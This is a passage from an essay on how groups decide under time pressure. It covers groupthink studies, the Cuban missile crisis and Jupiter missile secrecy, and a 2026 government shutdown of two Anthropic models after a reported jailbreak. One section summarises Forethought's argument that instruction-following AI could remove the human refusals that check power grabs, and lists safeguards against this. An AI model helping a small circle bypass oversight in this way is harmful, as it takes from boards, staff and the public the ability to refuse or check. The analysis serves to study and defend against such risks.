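| Failure to prepare at Pearl Harbor | 3 | Yes |

The total score is a poor guide to whether a group decided badly. Janis's best-known failure and his best-known success both score five, and Pearl Harbor has the lowest score despite being one of his original examples of groupthink. The groupthink cases average 5.5 and the others 4.5, but without Watergate the gap falls to half a point. All eight groups were cohesive and faced an outside threat, so neither can explain why only some of them decided badly. McCauley found that the best predictors of groupthink were isolation from outsiders, a leader who promoted one option, and members with similar backgrounds.

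The most ambitious comparison came from Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 1992. They studied ten cases using a Q-sort, in which a rater sorts a fixed set of statements by how well each describes a group. They drew the descriptions from books and articles about each case and compared them with the pattern that Janis's theory predicts. According to Esser, their results matched Janis's verdicts on all seven of his main cases, and they also found groupthink in Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany. Janis had suspected it in two American rescue missions as well, for the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* and the hostages in Iran, but neither fitted the pattern.

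Tetlock and colleagues then estimated how strongly each part of the theory led to the next. Faults in a group's organization and procedures were strongly linked to agreement-seeking, agreement-seeking to the symptoms, and the symptoms to poor decision-making. The links from cohesion and from a stressful situation were weak. These results are the best support for a reduced version of the theory. However, those books and articles were written by people who knew how each episode had ended. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who learn of a bad outcome tend to infer a bad process, so the histories may make the groups behind failures look worse than they were.

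Aldag and Fuller raise a similar problem with a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Esser and a colleague coded 88 statements from the official investigation and found that twice as many fitted groupthink as contradicted it. The ratio rose in the 24 hours before launch. But any group has to converge as it approaches a decision, and the study had no successful launch for comparison.

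Another study did include successes as well as failures. Janis and two colleagues examined 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 and scored each American decision for defects such as a poor search for information. When they found more defects, the outcome tended to be worse for American interests and the conflict tended to grow more. This gives some reason to worry about poor procedure, but it doesn't show that close-knit groups cause it.

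### Why friendship is a poor predictor

Experiments should be able to isolate the effect of cohesion. In 1998 Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies of groupthink, most of which used students. To create cohesion, researchers grouped friends together, told strangers they were compatible or offered a prize to the best group. In a 1977 experiment by Flowers, teams of friends handled a school staffing crisis no differently from teams of strangers. Leana found in 1985 that members of less cohesive groups held back more, the opposite of what Janis had predicted. A statistical summary of nine experiments found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions.

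The results that supported Janis usually depended on some other condition besides cohesion. When Esser and a colleague divided groups by how cohesive their members said they felt, the most cohesive groups made the worst decisions if they had no set procedure to follow. In another experiment, groups that were both cohesive and under threat made poor decisions, but so did groups that were neither.

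The results may be weak because students who have just met are a poor substitute for colleagues who have run a government together. Some researchers doubt that members of these groups saw themselves as a group at all. Janis's own account suggests another reason. He acknowledged evidence that people who feel accepted conform less, because they are less afraid of annoying their colleagues. Cohesion could therefore make people want to agree but also feel safer disagreeing, and the two effects might roughly cancel out.

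"Cohesion" can also mean several things. Nixon's advisers were loyal to him but, according to one analysis, didn't much like one another. The summary of nine experiments gives tentative evidence that cohesion might do harm in large groups when it rests on personal liking rather than on pride in the group or commitment to its task.

The theory as a whole has little support. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen studies in 25 years and noted that few of the experiments had produced worse decisions, the result that matters most. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, describes a 2000 study in which Won-Woo Park used a role-playing exercise to test 23 predicted relationships. Two were significant in the direction Janis expected and seven in the opposite direction. By the usual statistical standard, chance would produce about one significant result in 23, so Park's nine probably include some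 real effects, but most of the nine contradict Janis.

### A leader who speaks first

The evidence for the claim about leaders is stronger. In Flowers's experiment, groups proposed more solutions and mentioned more facts when the leader encouraged open discussion than when the leader pressed for a particular answer. Other researchers found that groups shared fewer facts and considered fewer proposals when the leader had a strong desire for power. In Leana's study, members of groups with directive leaders tended to accept the leader's proposal but privately agreed with it less. This looks more like obedience than the sincere belief Janis described. McCauley likewise thought that some of Kennedy's advisers had gone along with the Bay of Pigs plan without accepting it, as Schlesinger clearly had.

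Aldag and Fuller object that the result is partly true by definition, since a group whose leader doesn't allow people to explore alternatives will explore few of them. That is a fair criticism of counting proposals, but it applies less to counting facts. Flowers gave each member some information that nobody else in the group had, so she could count how much of it went unmentioned. A leader can push one answer without forbidding anyone to mention a relevant fact, so the finding that people mention fewer facts under such a leader is useful.

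Only one experiment in Esser's review tested isolation from outsiders, with mixed results. Isolated teams considered fewer options and made poorer decisions, as Janis predicted, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often. The evidence that isolation is a cause therefore comes mainly from the historical comparisons. The evidence for poor procedure is somewhat stronger, since three of four experiments found that it did some harm.

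Few of these studies measured how quickly groups decided. In a 1994 experiment by Richardson, groups with less directive leaders took longer, mentioned more facts and censored themselves less. Neither McCauley nor Tetlock and colleagues found that time pressure predicted groupthink. A deadline may still hurt a decision by giving the leader a reason to cut the discussion short, but the evidence doesn't show that time pressure alone makes a group seek agreement.

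### What it costs to disagree

Janis offered nine remedies. The leader should invite criticism and avoid stating a preference at the start. Several groups should work on the same question under different leaders, and members should test the group's ideas on trusted colleagues. The group should bring in outside experts and spend time working out what a rival's warning signals might mean. It should sometimes divide into subgroups, ask one member to play devil's advocate, and hold a second-chance meeting before the final choice.

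Janis admitted that these remedies have drawbacks. Open criticism can lead to long debates when a crisis needs an immediate answer, and it can leave people angry or hurt. Involving more people makes leaks more likely. He didn't estimate how much time a leader should expect to lose, but later experiments on disagreement give some idea.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. No student saw the full list. All three knew the same four good points about each weaker candidate, but each knew two bad points that the others didn't. To each student, the weaker candidates therefore appeared to have four good points and two bad ones, and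 the best candidate three of each. The students could discover their mistake only by comparing what they knew. The researchers first asked each student for a preference, then formed some groups whose members agreed and others whose members disagreed.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same weaker candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
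| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody was right, apparently because members had to explain their views and so mentioned more of what they knew. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that began in agreement. In one group that began in agreement, members exchanged no facts. They compared preferences and immediately made a decision.

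The benefit of a mistaken dissenter is uncertain. The difference between 7 and 26 per cent was barely statistically significant, and an earlier, similar study found no benefit from disagreement. Even with a mistaken dissenter, three quarters of the groups chose badly. The benefit of having one member who was right is much clearer, though the researchers could not assign that role entirely at random.

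A leader whose group already agrees might appoint a devil's advocate to supply the missing disagreement. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) reports an experiment in which groups of middle managers with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that sought consensus. Their members were less willing to accept the result, though, which could matter if the same people have to carry it out. With practice, groups also reached decisions faster. *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) found that groups using devil's advocacy considered more options and recommended better ones than groups that relied on an expert's advice.

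A sincere dissenter seems to work even better than a devil's advocate. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment that compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The devil's advocates either hid their own opinion, openly disagreed with the case they were making, or openly believed it. Groups produced better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the three, even the one who believed her own case. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a similar result from 201 employees and managers. Real differences of opinion did more than an appointed critic to stop groups from searching mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

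In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008) studied groups deciding whether to keep putting money into a losing option. Groups became less inclined to do so when their members already disagreed and they also had a devil's advocate. Appointing a critic may therefore help least in a group whose members all agree, even though that is where the leader most needs one.

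A more demanding substitute is a written case against the decision. Nemeth, interviewed by Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, says that the investment firm Finchwood Capital requires one after its staff have decided to buy a stock. The writer spends several days on it and then has to answer questions. Nemeth thinks this comes close to real dissent because the writer has to take the possibility of error seriously. Her example is one firm's practice, not a controlled test, but it gives a realistic idea of the time involved.

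### Agreement in the first week

The seven players in the eight-week example are not a close-knit group, since they work for different organizations and some may never have met. Groupthink is more likely inside the company, where the chief executive, the safety chief and a few senior engineers have built the system in secret and believe in the same mission. Their friendship alone is a poor guide to whether they will decide too soon. Who speaks first matters more, as does whether secrecy keeps out people who would disagree, even if nobody means to exclude them.

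Suppose the chief executive opens the first meeting by saying that the company must act. Three colleagues know the same four reasons in favour, such as the rival's recent progress and the company's shrinking lead. Each also knows two reasons against that the others haven't heard. For example, one has seen the system fail a test, and another has heard that the rival keeps a backup of its work elsewhere. Each therefore counts four reasons for and two against, although together they know six against. Since they already agree with the chief executive, they have little cause to tell each other what they know.

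The team would probably agree within days and leave large gaps in the plan. It might not have decided what to do if the halt lasted only three weeks, if the system damaged networks in a third country, or if the president refused permission. We can't infer from an experiment with students choosing a pilot how likely this is among executives with years of experience. But the experiments and the historical cases both suggest that the members of a group like this would share too little of what they know.

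Holding members accountable for the decision might not help. In one experiment, members who expected to account for their decision found it harder to agree and chose less risky options. But the political scientist Paul 't Hart and colleagues argued that accountability works when a group fears failure, not when it sees a chance of great success. A team that believes it can win the AI race in eight weeks is more likely to see a chance of great success than to fear failure.

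Better precautions would take little of the available time. The chief executive could ask for everyone's view in writing before giving an opinion, which might take an afternoon. A written case against the plan might take three days and a second-chance meeting one more, together about 7 per cent of the eight weeks. Bringing in an outsider with real doubts would probably help more but would also increase the risk of a leak. That risk is hard to compare with a few days' delay, because one leak could let the rival close off the opportunity.

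Skipping these steps may not save time. Once the company needs the government or the cloud provider, people outside the team will ask about the backup, the failed test and the risk of retaliation. The team will then have to find the answers. By that point it may be so committed that it treats the questions as obstruction, and its early agreement could contribute to a stall weeks later.

The chief executive might instead open the meeting by ruling the idea out. The team could agree just as quickly, and the president might never learn that there had been a decision to make.

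## When can a small circle shut everyone else out?

Groupthink is a fault in how a group reasons, while capture is about who takes part. If the president and the chief executive in the eight-week example spent a week attacking each other's arguments and reached a sensible answer, but never told the board, they would still have captured the decision. Conversely, all seven players could take part and still talk themselves into a bad plan. Capture happened twice in the missile crisis, first when a small group kept Congress and the allies out of the main choice, and then when a few of its members kept a secret from the rest.

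### A week of secrecy

In *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972), the CIA officer Sherman Kent recalled that several dozen senior officials worked for seven days in "unpenetrated secrecy". Practically nobody in the allied governments knew about the missiles. The White House wanted to hide its discovery from the Soviet Union until it was ready to act, and then to tell the allies first. The ExComm did not officially exist when it debated the blockade. According to the JFK Library, Kennedy formally established it on 22 October, the day he announced the blockade.

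The ExComm planned to give the British formal notice twelve hours before Kennedy's speech, the French and West Germans about four hours after that, and the Canadians later still. The CIA had already briefed several British intelligence officers in Washington on 19 October. But the envoys who flew to Europe came to announce a decision, and the allies could only react to it. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wondered aloud whether a private ultimatum to Khrushchev might have been better. Kennedy had considered the allies' safety without consulting them. According to a record at the Wilson Center, Dean Acheson told President de Gaulle of France that Kennedy had given up the idea of an air strike partly because it would have exposed the European allies to reprisals.

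Congress had a stronger claim to a say, since the Constitution gives it the power to declare war. Kennedy briefed its leaders just before he went on television. History News Network's *Cuban Missile Crisis, October 22* recounts that the briefing went badly. Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate's armed services committee, wanted an invasion as soon as possible. So did William Fulbright, despite his earlier misgivings about the Bay of Pigs. He called a blockade the worst alternative because stopping a Soviet ship meant confronting the Soviet Union directly. Kennedy argued with them, then left to make his speech. He remarked that the best off were "the people whose advice is not taken", because every option was so dangerous.

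If the senators had joined on the first day, when Kennedy favoured an air strike and most of his advisers wanted some kind of attack, their support for an attack might have settled the matter before anyone had worked out the case for a blockade. Secrecy gave the ExComm several days to change its mind, so in this case keeping people out allowed a slower and probably better decision. That was partly luck, because Kennedy did not know beforehand that the senators would be more warlike than his advisers. A different president could use the same secrecy to avoid hearing from people who urged restraint.

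Leaving the allies out did modest harm. Macmillan was annoyed, according to the leader of the British opposition, but Britain, France and West Germany all supported the blockade. Gladman and Archambault (2010), in *Confronting the 'Essence of Decision'*, write that Canada's government had misgivings about the lack of consultation and was slower to raise the readiness of its forces. But they mostly blame Canada's own decision-making for the delay, since its military chiefs could have raised readiness without asking the cabinet.

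### Nine people and the Jupiters

On the evening of 27 October, after a day of ExComm meetings, Kennedy met eight advisers in his office. They agreed that Robert Kennedy should privately tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey. In one of the participants' accounts collected by the National Security Archive, McGeorge Bundy wrote that the group agreed "without hesitation" to tell nobody else, because even some of Kennedy's closest advisers might think that the promise betrayed an ally. The group therefore excluded people who might object, as well as people who might talk.

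Accounts differ on how many people knew. Bundy counted nine, Theodore Sorensen remembered six, and Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that only two or three people knew besides himself and his brother. Portside's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023) names the same nine as Bundy. They do not include Vice President Lyndon Johnson or Adlai Stevenson, who had taken the lead in proposing a trade.

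Keeping the concession secret saved a lot of time. NATO had formally approved the missiles in Turkey, and Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that its procedures meant withdrawal would take four or five months. He also said that announcing it immediately would tear the alliance apart. Nine people bypassed NATO and made a commitment in one evening, and Khrushchev announced his own withdrawal the next day. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein argue that the concession gave Khrushchev a positive reason to back down when threats alone might have failed, though nobody can be sure that he would have refused without it.

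People outside the circle bore much of the harm. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how Kennedy misled three former presidents about the settlement. His brother Robert returned a letter in which Khrushchev tried to confirm the bargain, saying such a document could do "irreparable harm" to his political career. A magazine article accused Stevenson of having wanted "a Munich", a line Kennedy himself had written on a draft. McNamara and Rusk told Congress there had been no deal. Sorensen later cut the evidence from Robert Kennedy's diary before publication.

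For more than 25 years, the public therefore believed that Khrushchev had backed down because Kennedy was tough. Protecting NATO explains why Kennedy kept the promise quiet in October 1962, but it is a much weaker explanation for the attack on Stevenson, which mainly protected Kennedy. Once a small circle has a secret, its members can keep using it for purposes that outsiders can't question, and other leaders may learn the wrong lesson from the episode.

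### Keeping the promise

Nine people could make the promise, but they needed other governments' cooperation to carry it out. Italy and Turkey had both signed agreements to accept Jupiters, and the United States decided to withdraw the missiles from both countries so that the Turkish withdrawal would attract less attention. Italy agreed fairly quickly. Turkey's foreign minister accepted in January 1963 but admitted that his country's armed forces had the final say, and American officials worried that Turkish defence officials would stall. Documents posted by the National Security Archive (2023) show that the United States won them over by reversing planned cuts in military aid, promising more aid, and sending a missile submarine to visit the port of Izmir. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April, nearly six months after Robert Kennedy had spoken of removing them in four or five months.

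Turkey's generals had no part in the decision of 27 October, but they had an *informal veto*, the power to block an act by withholding cooperation that it needs. People can use an informal veto only if they understand what they are helping with. The American air force might have had one too, but its leaders did not know they were carrying out a bargain. The Pentagon lawyer in charge of the withdrawal did not know either, because McNamara had told him not to ask.

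The secret also became harder to keep once the missiles started to move. In January 1963 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome and found that "almost everyone" he spoke to suspected an agreement with the Soviet Union. One clue was that the Americans wanted to start removing the missiles by 1 April. Several senators also suspected a trade, but none could prove it.

### Why leaders need other people

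Kennedy's circle needed help from people it had not consulted, as most leaders in history have. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what would happen if AI systems could give that help instead. Forethought is a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. The report is about illegal seizures of power, much more extreme than anything in the eight-week example, but its general argument also applies to smaller decisions.

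According to this argument, even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom will refuse orders they think are illegal or wrong. A leader who expects refusals has to hold back. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that leaders who centralize power usually need justifications that a broad group of supporters can accept. He also mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied. If AI systems could do these people's work and would simply follow instructions, leaders would have less need to persuade anyone.

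AI can weaken an informal veto long before it replaces everybody. Suppose an operation needs m of a company's n engineers. The engineers can block it only if at least

n − m + 1

of them refuse. If there are 50 engineers and the work needs 40, eleven refusals are enough. If AI does most of the work and the operation needs only ten engineers, 41 have to refuse. If it needs none, all 50 can refuse and change nothing. This assumes that the engineers are interchangeable. A single specialist whom nobody can replace still has a veto.

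The second part of the argument is that few people may have access to the most advanced systems. Forethought expects fewer organizations to build them, because costs are rising, because AI may speed up its own development and so widen the leader's advantage, and because governments may merge projects for security. Within each organization, managers will probably restrict the most dangerous abilities to fewer staff, though senior executives and officials could still demand access for themselves. As AI takes over research, fewer people will need to work with the newest system, so fewer will know what it can do. People outside this group would lose their chance to refuse and would have no comparable system to check the group's claims.

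These forecasts depend on AI far more capable than any that existed when the report came out in April 2025. The claim about cooperation is better supported, because the Jupiter case bears it out. Turkey's generals could bargain because the United States needed them. Stevenson and Johnson had no such leverage, since nobody needed their help to deliver a message.

### Safeguards against a small circle

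Forethought proposes three kinds of protection. The first is a set of rules for how AI systems behave, such as following the law and refusing to help anyone bypass a developer's security. The second is technical enforcement, including independent audits for hidden loyalties and security measures that bind even the most senior executives. The third is to give more people the information and authority to object. Developers would tell employees, officials, legislators from all the main parties and outside auditors what their unreleased systems can do. Boards would be independent, whistleblowers would have legal protection, and contracts between companies and governments would let either side veto especially dangerous uses.

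Training an AI system to refuse illegal orders would restore part of the check that human staff provide. It would not necessarily prevent capture in the eight-week example, though, because a president might be able to order the operation lawfully without consulting the board. A narrower proposal in the same report fits this case better: a company's AI should not help executives undermine the board's ability to oversee them. Even then, the board would need to know about the operation to oversee it.

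A leader could also remove the safeguards, but Forethought argues that some, such as contracts, need another party's consent to change, and that removing others would alert people with the power to resist. It adds that many leaders would take an opportunity that arose but would not work to create one. That seems plausible for a chief executive who has eight weeks to act and may never have planned to exclude anyone.

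Wider access also makes theft and misuse more likely, so Forethought would share dangerous abilities only with selected people and have several bodies monitor their use. Forethought's rules could slow ordinary work, which would give executives a respectable reason to drop them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world but warns that badly executed plans to deal with it could backfire.

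### What could still stop it

If competitors catch up within months, they can expose or resist a group that misuses its lead in AI, which is a good reason to doubt that a small circle could stay dominant for years. This matters less for a single decision, because eight weeks is shorter than the average lead that Epoch AI measured, and developers also use new models internally before releasing them. A short lead could also make capture more tempting, since a leader who expects to lose an advantage soon has less time to consult anyone.

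AI systems also need chips, electricity and buildings, all of which people maintain. Those people's power depends on the timescale. A chip maker can hold back a company's plans for next year but has little influence over an operation that will run next month on chips the company already owns. A cloud provider has a much stronger informal veto if it knows what its machines are being used for, because it can switch them off within hours. The state also has police and soldiers, and a chief executive who acted without the government would risk arrest, so the most likely circle in the example includes the president.

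Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and may not carry over to AI workforces that act much faster. Even without AI, a court or a legislature could easily take longer than eight weeks to respond.

The last obstacle is that somebody might talk. The record of 1962 is mixed, since nine people kept the Jupiter promise for decades but could not prevent suspicion within three months. A rough calculation shows why both numbers and time matter. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in any week, independently of the others. For a group of n people over w weeks, the chance that nobody leaks is

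0.999ⁿʷ.

With a made-up leak rate, sixty people would have a 94 per cent chance of keeping the secret for one week, but only a 62 per cent chance of keeping it for eight. Nine people would have a 93 per cent chance of keeping it for eight weeks. Real leaks often come from people who disapprove, so a circle that excludes likely objectors would be even less likely to leak. Fear of leaks therefore stops some captures and encourages others, because the easiest way to reduce the risk is to tell fewer people.

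### Capture in the eighth week, or the first

The acts of 1962 and 1963 differed in how much time the deciders had and whose help they needed.

| Act | Time taken | Who knew | Outside help needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the blockade | Less than a week | A few score officials | None until the navy had to enforce it |
| Promising to remove the Jupiters | One evening | Nine people | None |
| Removing the Jupiters | Nearly six months | Officials in several countries, most of them unaware of the promise | Italy's government and Turkey's armed forces |

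Small groups captured decisions most easily when they had a secret, faced an urgent deadline and could complete the act themselves. The eight-week example already has the first two features, because the system is unreleased and the opportunity will close. The chief executive controls the system, so access could also be limited to a few people, especially if a handful of engineers can run it.

Outside help is the condition most likely to fail. The president and the chief executive need the cloud provider's consent if the system runs in the provider's data centres and the provider knows what is happening, but not if the company has its own data centres. They could also do without the intelligence chief, though they would know less about the rival. They would need the defence secretary mainly afterwards, to deal with retaliation. The safety chief would be harder to leave out because somebody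 has to judge whether the system will do only what its operators ask, although a chief executive in a hurry might accept the engineers' word. The board has the clearest formal right to object, but it is the least able to do so in practice because it contributes nothing the operation needs.

Even a leader without personal ambition may want a smaller circle to save time. In the estimate based on 1962, unfamiliar procedures took about 22 days. Five approvals, sought one after another and restarted after every refusal, took another 31 on average. Together they use up 53 of the 56 days, before any bargaining over the size of the operation. With only two approvers, the approvals take about eight days, so leaving out three people saves about 22 days. A chief executive who did this calculation could sincerely believe that consulting everyone meant deciding to do nothing. The same reasoning would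 appeal to a chief executive who simply disliked being contradicted, and outsiders could not tell the two apart.

Timing affects who gets left out. In the first week, leaders exclude people mainly to protect the secret, and may intend to include them later. By the seventh week, they exclude anyone who might ask for another study, which probably means the safety chief and the board. They then make the final decision without the people whose objections remain unanswered.

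Quicker consultation would reduce the temptation to leave people out. If all the approvers review the plan at once, with the same chance of refusal as before and a restart after each refusal, five people take about 21 days and two take about seven, so leaving out three people saves 14 days instead of 22. If the five had agreed beforehand on what would justify such an operation, and each then said yes 95 per cent of the time instead of 80, the saving would shrink further, to about four days. However, an approver who almost always says yes is a weaker check unless the agreed conditions are strict.

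## What did the June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models show?

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. By about ten that night, Anthropic had switched both off for everybody. Officials issued the order a day after Amazon warned them about one of the models, but took 18 days to lift it. The government was restricting an American product, not using AI against a rival, so this was not a decisive AI act. But those involved resemble the players in the eight-week example. They included a president, members of his cabinet, an intelligence agency, an AI company's chief executive and a cloud provider, and they had to act quickly on disputed facts.

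### A dispute older than the release

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that would use it to defend computer systems.

The company and the administration were already on bad terms. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and in February the department labelled it a "supply chain risk". Relations improved in April, when Anthropic withheld an earlier Mythos model from the public and consulted security agencies about who should have it. They then worsened, according to a Washington Post report relayed in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera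 and Nolan, 2026). Officials approved 111 more organizations for access, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Before Fable came out, the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and defends government networks, was pressing for emergency export controls.

The Post's story makes Amazon's warning look less decisive, though Gizmodo pointed out that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the newspaper. But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the shutdown. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had cut off the telecommunications firm without needing a threat. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*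 (Albergotti, 2026) likewise cites a source who said that suspicions about a China-linked group partly prompted the order.

The decision came about a day after Amazon's warning and about two weeks after the earlier threat. Two weeks seems the fairer measure of how long it took, because officials had already picked out the tool they would use.

The same administration had been much slower to agree on a general policy. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that President Trump postponed an executive order on advanced AI, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, and issued a slimmer version a few weeks later. The order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework that would let companies show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and ruled out mandatory licensing. Officials told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test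 of the order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. In the days after the release, Amazon's researchers found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past some of Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they told him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and stressed that he was worried about every leading company's models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning,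 according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday differ from the start. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* identifies a 13 June Politico story as the most detailed account and quotes its description of a "frantic 24-hour effort" by senior officials. According to Fortune (2026), Politico also reported that officials regarded export controls as a last resort and that Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making a bad decision.

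People close to Anthropic say that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, phoned Amodei at Trump's direction, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Lutnick's letter imposing the controls arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after that deadline. Amodei then called Lutnick back, having realized that the company would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick told him this was the goal.

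The table compares what officials and people close to Anthropic told Axios, Fortune and Fox Business. Most of them spoke anonymously.

| Point in dispute | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | Anthropic failed to honour the June executive order | The government knew the date and did not object |
| First contact on Friday | Hours of talks from early in the day | A call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline |
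| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| Information given | Anthropic knew about the weakness and brushed it off | The government gave no details of the threat |
| Response | Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the models | The company never refused to fix anything |

Anthropic's side gave two accounts of the government's position before launch. One source said only that the government had not objected, while the company told Axios that it had received explicit approval. The government's and Anthropic's accounts of the information may be easier to reconcile. Amazon had already told Anthropic what it had found, so officials may have assumed that the company knew what they meant. Anthropic thought the finding was minor, so it may have expected the government to present something more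 serious.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), posted that night, said that Lutnick's letter contained no specifics, that the company had received only verbal evidence, and that other public models could do what Amazon had got Fable to do. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Officials maintained that the weakness exposed dangerous abilities, but they have not published the tests that would settle the matter.

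### A letter made for chip exports

The Commerce Department used an existing power. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce uses these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one so broad. American export rules also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out.

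Allison's Model II predicts much of this, since most of Washington's quick procedures block or restrict something. It also suggests that the complete shutdown was a side effect of using a tool designed for another purpose. But if the official's account of the call is right, Lutnick wanted a complete shutdown and used a rule about foreigners to get one. That looks more like the White House redrawing the U-2 flights over Cuba in one evening, when leaders changed a routine to get what they wanted. In both cases, they were cutting back something already under way.

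Model II's account of how slowly news travels fit the June shutdown less well. In the eight-week example, an official who heard about a dangerous capability would ask for an evaluation, and two or three weeks would pass. In June the news reached Bessent, a cabinet secretary, within a day because the head of one of the world's largest companies was already on the phone to the White House. The same information from a junior engineer might have taken much longer to reach him. Bessent was also ready to listen because he was leading the administration's response to Mythos.

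The order's legal basis was uncertain, but that did not delay compliance. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members asked Lutnick how the facts met a rule about military-intelligence uses. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties, and Anthropic complied within five hours while saying publicly that it disagreed.

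### Who was consulted?

The government issued the order so quickly that it may not have consulted its technical experts. The best evidence for this is testimony from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. He told a House committee that the order had no interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not require their formal approval.

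The claim that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, were left out is probably wrong about the NSA and unproven about CAISI. If the Post's report is right, the NSA was one of the main advocates of controls. Kessler's testimony doesn't rule out a role for either agency. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was CAISI's job. He also denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on the government's own evaluation. A US official told Axios that the government ran tests once it became apparent that the issue needed attention, which leaves open whether the tests came before or after the letter.

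Whether this was capture depends on who had a right to take part. The House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed a law that requires the government to consult across agencies and give public notice before it controls a new "emerging" technology. If that law applied, a few officials bypassed departments that had a formal say, but Kessler says it didn't, in which case those departments had no such right. Congress learned about the order from the news, and six days later the four members were still asking who could restore access. Still, the group involved was not especially small. Trump, Lutnick and Bessent took part, and several other senior officials heard from companies or spoke to Anthropic. The press had much of the story within a day.

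The evidence for Allison's rule about offices is mixed. Bessent was an odd person to lead on software security, but he worried that hackers could use Mythos to attack the financial system, which is the treasury secretary's concern. Lutnick fits the rule less well, because he used a department that promotes American exports to ban one. Personal commitments seem to have mattered too. An official told Axios that some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic another chance and now felt let down. But none of the reports names an official who opposed the order, so there is no sign that bargaining produced a compromise nobody wanted. Lutnick acted on the president's instructions, as Krasner would have expected.

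It is impossible to judge whether groupthink affected the decision without records of what the officials said to one another. They did hear the opposing case on Friday, but from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose and a bad reputation in the White House. The independent experts who thought the danger was exaggerated spoke up after the shutdown. An outsider with no stake in the company might have been more persuasive on Friday afternoon, though nothing shows whether anyone looked for one.

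### Eighteen days to undo one letter

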